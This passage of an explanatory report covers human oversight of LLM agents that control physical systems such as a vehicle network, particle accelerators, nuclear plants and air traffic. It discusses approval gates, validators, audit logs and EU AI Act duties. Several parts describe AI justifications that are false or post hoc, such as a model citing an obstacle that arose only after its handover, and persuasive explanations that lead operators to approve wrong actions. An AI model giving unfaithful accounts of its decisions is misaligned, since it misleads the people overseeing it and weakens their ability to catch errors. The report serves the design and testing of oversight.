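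People cannot approve individual actions when the control cycle is 300 milliseconds. Reading a 50-word justification at 250 words a minute takes 12 seconds, or 40 cycles. ENWAR 3.0 makes 12,000 decisions an hour, so spending only ten seconds on each would take 33 hours of work for every hour of operation. The model's written report also arrives only after the action.

People can still approve the rules beforehand, such as the handover margin, the list of permitted actions and which agent versions to use for each combination of sensor flags. During operation, a supervisor can look at the exceptions, which come to 12 an hour if one decision in a thousand needs attention. The other decisions can be reviewed later.

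### Osprey: approval before the hardware moves

It is practical for an operator to approve an accelerator experiment beforehand, because the experiment can wait. The delay is also worthwhile. At the Advanced Light Source, any interruption of the beam causes a loss of at least 30 minutes and affects dozens of experiments, according to Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*.

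Osprey turns an operator's request into a structured task and picks out the relevant tools. A language model then writes a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of each step, before any tool runs. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. If a step needs code, the model outlines what the script should do, defines the format of the results, and then writes the script. Software analyses the script before it runs, and a person can also read it. Scripts are read-only by default. At the Advanced Light Source, an operator must approve any script that writes to the control system.

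Much of this oversight is configurable. Hellert and colleagues describe typed commands that can, while the system is running, switch plan review on or change which operations need approval. An auditor therefore needs to know which settings were in force at the time of an action and who was allowed to change them.

The published demonstration is one experiment on the live accelerator's insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that make the electron beam emit X-rays. The operator asked Osprey to move each device from its widest gap to its narrowest and back, with 30 points in each direction, waiting five seconds at each point and then measuring the beam size five times in a second. This takes about six minutes per device. If a single approval covers the script, the operator approves all 60 movements at once, so the list of gap settings matters more than the model's description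 of them. A sensible plan can still produce a script that confuses millimetres with centimetres. Osprey lets a facility set limits for each control channel, which would catch such a mistake if the limits are tight enough.

The experiment worked, and the beam size showed no significant dependence on the direction of movement, as expected. Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, and call this a speedup of two orders of magnitude. Their baseline is the typical time for writing such scripts by hand, not an expert's measured time on the same task. Cutting five hours to three minutes would be a 100-fold speedup. Elsewhere they put the manual work at "a couple of hours", which would make the speedup about 40-fold. The measurement takes about an hour either way, so even with the larger saving, the whole job would shrink from six hours to a little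 over one.

The papers describe the oversight but don't report how many plans operators rejected or changed, how long approval took, or how often an operator missed a dangerous step. A facility could test this oversight by running Osprey against a simulated control system, inserting a wrong channel or an excessive setting into some of the plans, and counting how many of these errors the operators catch.

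More recent use has been cautious. Du and colleagues report that most of the Osprey deployment at the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois only reads data. Where it may write to the machine, software checks each command against a list of allowed channels and each channel's limits. To measure the beam in the injector, the agent runs an existing routine instead of creating its own. Osprey does not yet resolve conflicts between agents that try to act on the same part of the machine, which would matter more if facilities allowed more write access.

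Du and colleagues also recommend tying each approval to a specific target, change and set of conditions, and checking it again just before execution. Otherwise an approval given at 10:00 could authorise an action at 10:20, after the machine's state has changed. In their scheme, software must use the approval record to confirm that an action is authorised and a fresh measurement to confirm that it is complete. It can't rely on an agent's own account of events for either.

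People may stop reading approval requests if they receive too many. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a trapped-ion laboratory that limits the number of requests. Software works out what each program would do to the hardware and evaluates only those effects. The operator approves the few actions with irreversible consequences, such as losing all the ions by switching off the radio-frequency field that holds them in place.

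*Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for X-ray instruments, places the language model outside the safety system. Device controllers and independent hardware reject unsafe commands, whether they come from the model or a person. A false justification can mislead the scientist and waste an experiment, but it cannot remove the physical protection.

### Proposals for nuclear plants and air traffic control

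A supervisor who returns to a control room after ten minutes cannot read everything that several agents wrote in that time. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes a design for nuclear power plants that addresses this problem. Language-model agents watch alarms, find procedures and prepare briefings. They can read plant data, but only the human operators control the plant.

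Each agent has a limited role. The alarm agent reports alarms but may not diagnose their cause without explicit evidence. The procedure agent can quote the conditions for starting a procedure, but it may not state that the plant meets them unless someone has checked current readings. Another agent challenges unsupported claims. These limits are meant to prevent an agent that is reliable on one subject from giving confident advice on another.

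Every tool result carries its source, its time, the query that produced it and the scope of that query. A procedure also needs its revision number. If one agent reads a valve's position at 10:14:03 and another explains the situation at 10:16:20, the explanation rests on data that are 137 seconds old. An operator should be able to see that without searching a transcript. Agents that have nothing to add must say so, because silence could also mean that an agent has crashed.

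*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) sets out ten requirements for air traffic control, including complete records of the path from data to recommendation. The design stores past versions of the system's knowledge so that an investigator can reconstruct what it contained at the time of a decision. A separate component determines how strongly the system may intervene. The system can inform the controller, recommend an action, recommend it urgently, or prepare an action that the controller accepts with a single confirmation. The design excludes fully autonomous action because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In Hildebrandt's example, two aircraft will come into conflict in four to five minutes, which leaves time for an urgent recommendation and a human decision.

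Both designs are proposals. Neither paper reports a test with operators, and Hildebrandt describes the air-traffic requirements as "proposed rather than validated". *AI for Control Systems*, from the German research centre DESY, combines similar ideas: a trial run of each action in a simulated environment where one exists, human approval, and a log that software can add to but not alter. Its prototypes have successfully written data-analysis code and data models for telescopes, but the control-room pilot has not yet taken place.

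The evidence for audit trails is better. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept every message between a scientist and a team of agents during three experiments at a New York X-ray facility, which totalled more than 50 active hours. An auditing agent then traced decisions back to the ideas and findings behind them. It accepted a link between two events only if at least two of three model-based checks agreed. People and models from another company labelled samples for comparison.

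The audit found that 59 to 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and that about half of all decisions used another participant's input. A log of only the final commands would have omitted most of this. Luthra and colleagues cite earlier work on microscopes by Kalinin and colleagues, in which researchers could not fully recover the reasons for decisions from instrument records. Even a complete transcript may give no sign of errors that everybody missed, and it preserves the reasons an agent wrote down, whether or not they influenced its choice.

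### When a justification makes people accept wrong advice

An operator who reads a convincing justification may catch fewer errors than one who reads none. Hildebrandt points to research on human reliability suggesting that, if a machine's diagnoses are not accurate enough, the harm from people's tendency to follow them can outweigh the benefit of the advice.

A simple model shows how such a threshold arises. Let h be the share of cases that a person gets right alone, m the share that the machine gets right, and r the share of wrong advice that the person follows. Assume that the person always accepts correct advice and otherwise judges as well as before. The accuracy of the two together is

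m + (1 − m)(1 − r)h.

If h is 90% and the person follows half of the wrong advice, the machine must be right more than 82% of the time to improve on the person alone. If more persuasive explanations raise r to 80%, the same machine becomes less useful, because it must now be right more than 88% of the time.

Average accuracy can also hide the harm. In the invented example below, operators review 1,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are wrong. Approving a wrong action carries a penalty of 50, and rejecting a good one carries a penalty of 1.

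| | Without a justification | With a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions approved (of 100) | 40 | 55 |
| Good actions rejected (of 900) | 90 | 27 |
| Correct decisions | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Total cost | 2,090 | 2,777 |

The justification makes operators more accurate overall because they reject fewer good actions. But they also approve 15 more wrong ones, and the total cost rises by a third. The more dangerous version would therefore score better in an evaluation based only on the share of correct decisions, or on whether operators found the explanations helpful.

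In ENWAR 3.0's priming session, the human scorers gave their highest mark to the answer with the false argument about the vehicle's bearing. This is only a small warning, because they were rating overall quality, not deciding whether to approve an action. Nazar and colleagues did not test whether the reports helped anyone notice a bad handover. The Osprey papers contain no such test either, and Hildebrandt lists effects on trust and decision quality among the things to measure in a future prototype.

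Before deployment, a builder can test how justifications affect operators' decisions. Operators review recorded situations, some with a wrong proposed action, under the time pressure they would face at work. One group sees only the proposal and the data, another also sees the model's free-text justification, and a third sees a justification that software filled in from logged fields. The builder records wrong approvals, needless rejections and the time taken. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of wrong actions caught, at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 170 reviews of wrong actions. Each group needs more reviews if a few operators do all the reviewing, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

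Some of the wrong proposals should come with fluent, plausible justifications. If every wrong proposal has an obviously bad justification, the test will make justifications seem more protective than they are.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as transport, where a failure could endanger people's lives or health. ENWAR 3.0 could fall into this class if vehicles relied on its link to avoid collisions.

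The duties for such systems have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose rules now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

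*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a sectoral approach to avoid overlapping rules, and that it also changed the civil aviation regulation. Someone building a warehouse robot should therefore start with the machinery regulation.

The Act's record-keeping rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the fuller text, under which the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring once it is in use.

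Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every action, so a fast control loop can comply if people can supervise and interrupt it.

None of this requires a faithful justification. Article 12 requires a record of events, and a system could keep a perfect record while giving false reasons for every decision. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but it does not cover critical infrastructure.

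Builders also lack most of the technical standards that would specify how to comply. A system that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

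Functional-safety standards do not fill the gap. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 probably covers only the hardware that a large language model runs on, so it offers no way to certify the model's decisions or explanations. For now, a builder who wants faithful justifications has to set that requirement and test whether it is met without help from the law.

Complying with the logging rule may not give investigators enough information either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is a proposed reading of the law, not an official interpretation. It is persuasive for a system like Osprey, where an investigator would need to know what the operator saw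 before pressing "approve".

### A minimum log for incident review

The log below would let an investigator reconstruct a decision and run it again. Ordinary software should write the log, using one clock for all components.

| Record | What to store | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact text the language model received, and the sensor data with their times | What information was available? |
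| Degradation flags | Each flag, with its score and threshold | Which sensors counted as reliable? |
| Agent calls | Every request and its arguments, including failed and repeated calls | Did the orchestrator call the right agents? |
| Agent results | Each value, its unit, the agent's version and the time of the reading | Were the results correct and recent? |
| Versions and settings | The language model, prompt, rules, software and approval settings | Can engineers reproduce the decision? |
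| Validator verdict | Accepted, amended or rejected, the rule applied, and the action before and after | Did a check change the decision? |
| Action | The command, the time it took effect and the measured result | What happened? |
| Justification | The text, whether a template or a model produced it, and when | Does it rely on anything learned after the action? |
| People | What each person saw, approved or overrode, and when | Could someone have intervened? |

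The time of the justification is easy to leave out of the log. Suppose ENWAR 3.0 hands a vehicle over 290 milliseconds into a cycle, a bus blocks the first station's link one second later, and the model finishes its justification after 2.5 seconds. If the model's input includes data from after the handover, the justification may cite the bus as the reason for it. The sensor log would confirm that the bus was there, but the bus cannot have caused a handover that happened before it blocked the link. To expose this error, the log needs to include the time of the action, the time of the justification, and the latest data the model had when it wrote the justification.

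Du and colleagues recommend storing both the time an event occurred and the time the system recorded it. They also advise distinguishing a check that found nothing from one that never ran. For example, an empty list of radar faults is reassuring only if the fault detector was working.

Storage limits how much raw data a roadside station can keep. At an assumed 2 bytes per value, one processed radar frame takes up about 262 kilobytes, or 3.1 gigabytes an hour for all frames. If the text fields take 2 kilobytes per decision, they need only 24 megabytes an hour. A station could keep the text fields for every decision and hold the last ten minutes of sensor data in a buffer, about half a gigabyte for the radar. Software would save the buffer permanently after a handover, a rejected action, a fallback or a lost connection. It should also save some randomly chosen ordinary periods, because otherwise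 no sensor data would be kept for wrong decisions that don't trigger a save.

Reproducing a decision also requires the same model. If a provider retires or silently updates a hosted model, the log still contains the original model's output, but engineers can no longer test whether changing one input would have changed its decision. This is a reason to store a local copy of the weights wherever the model's choices affect safety. Before any incident, a builder can check the logs and the stored model by picking 20 logged decisions at random and asking an engineer who did not work on the system to reconstruct and rerun each one.
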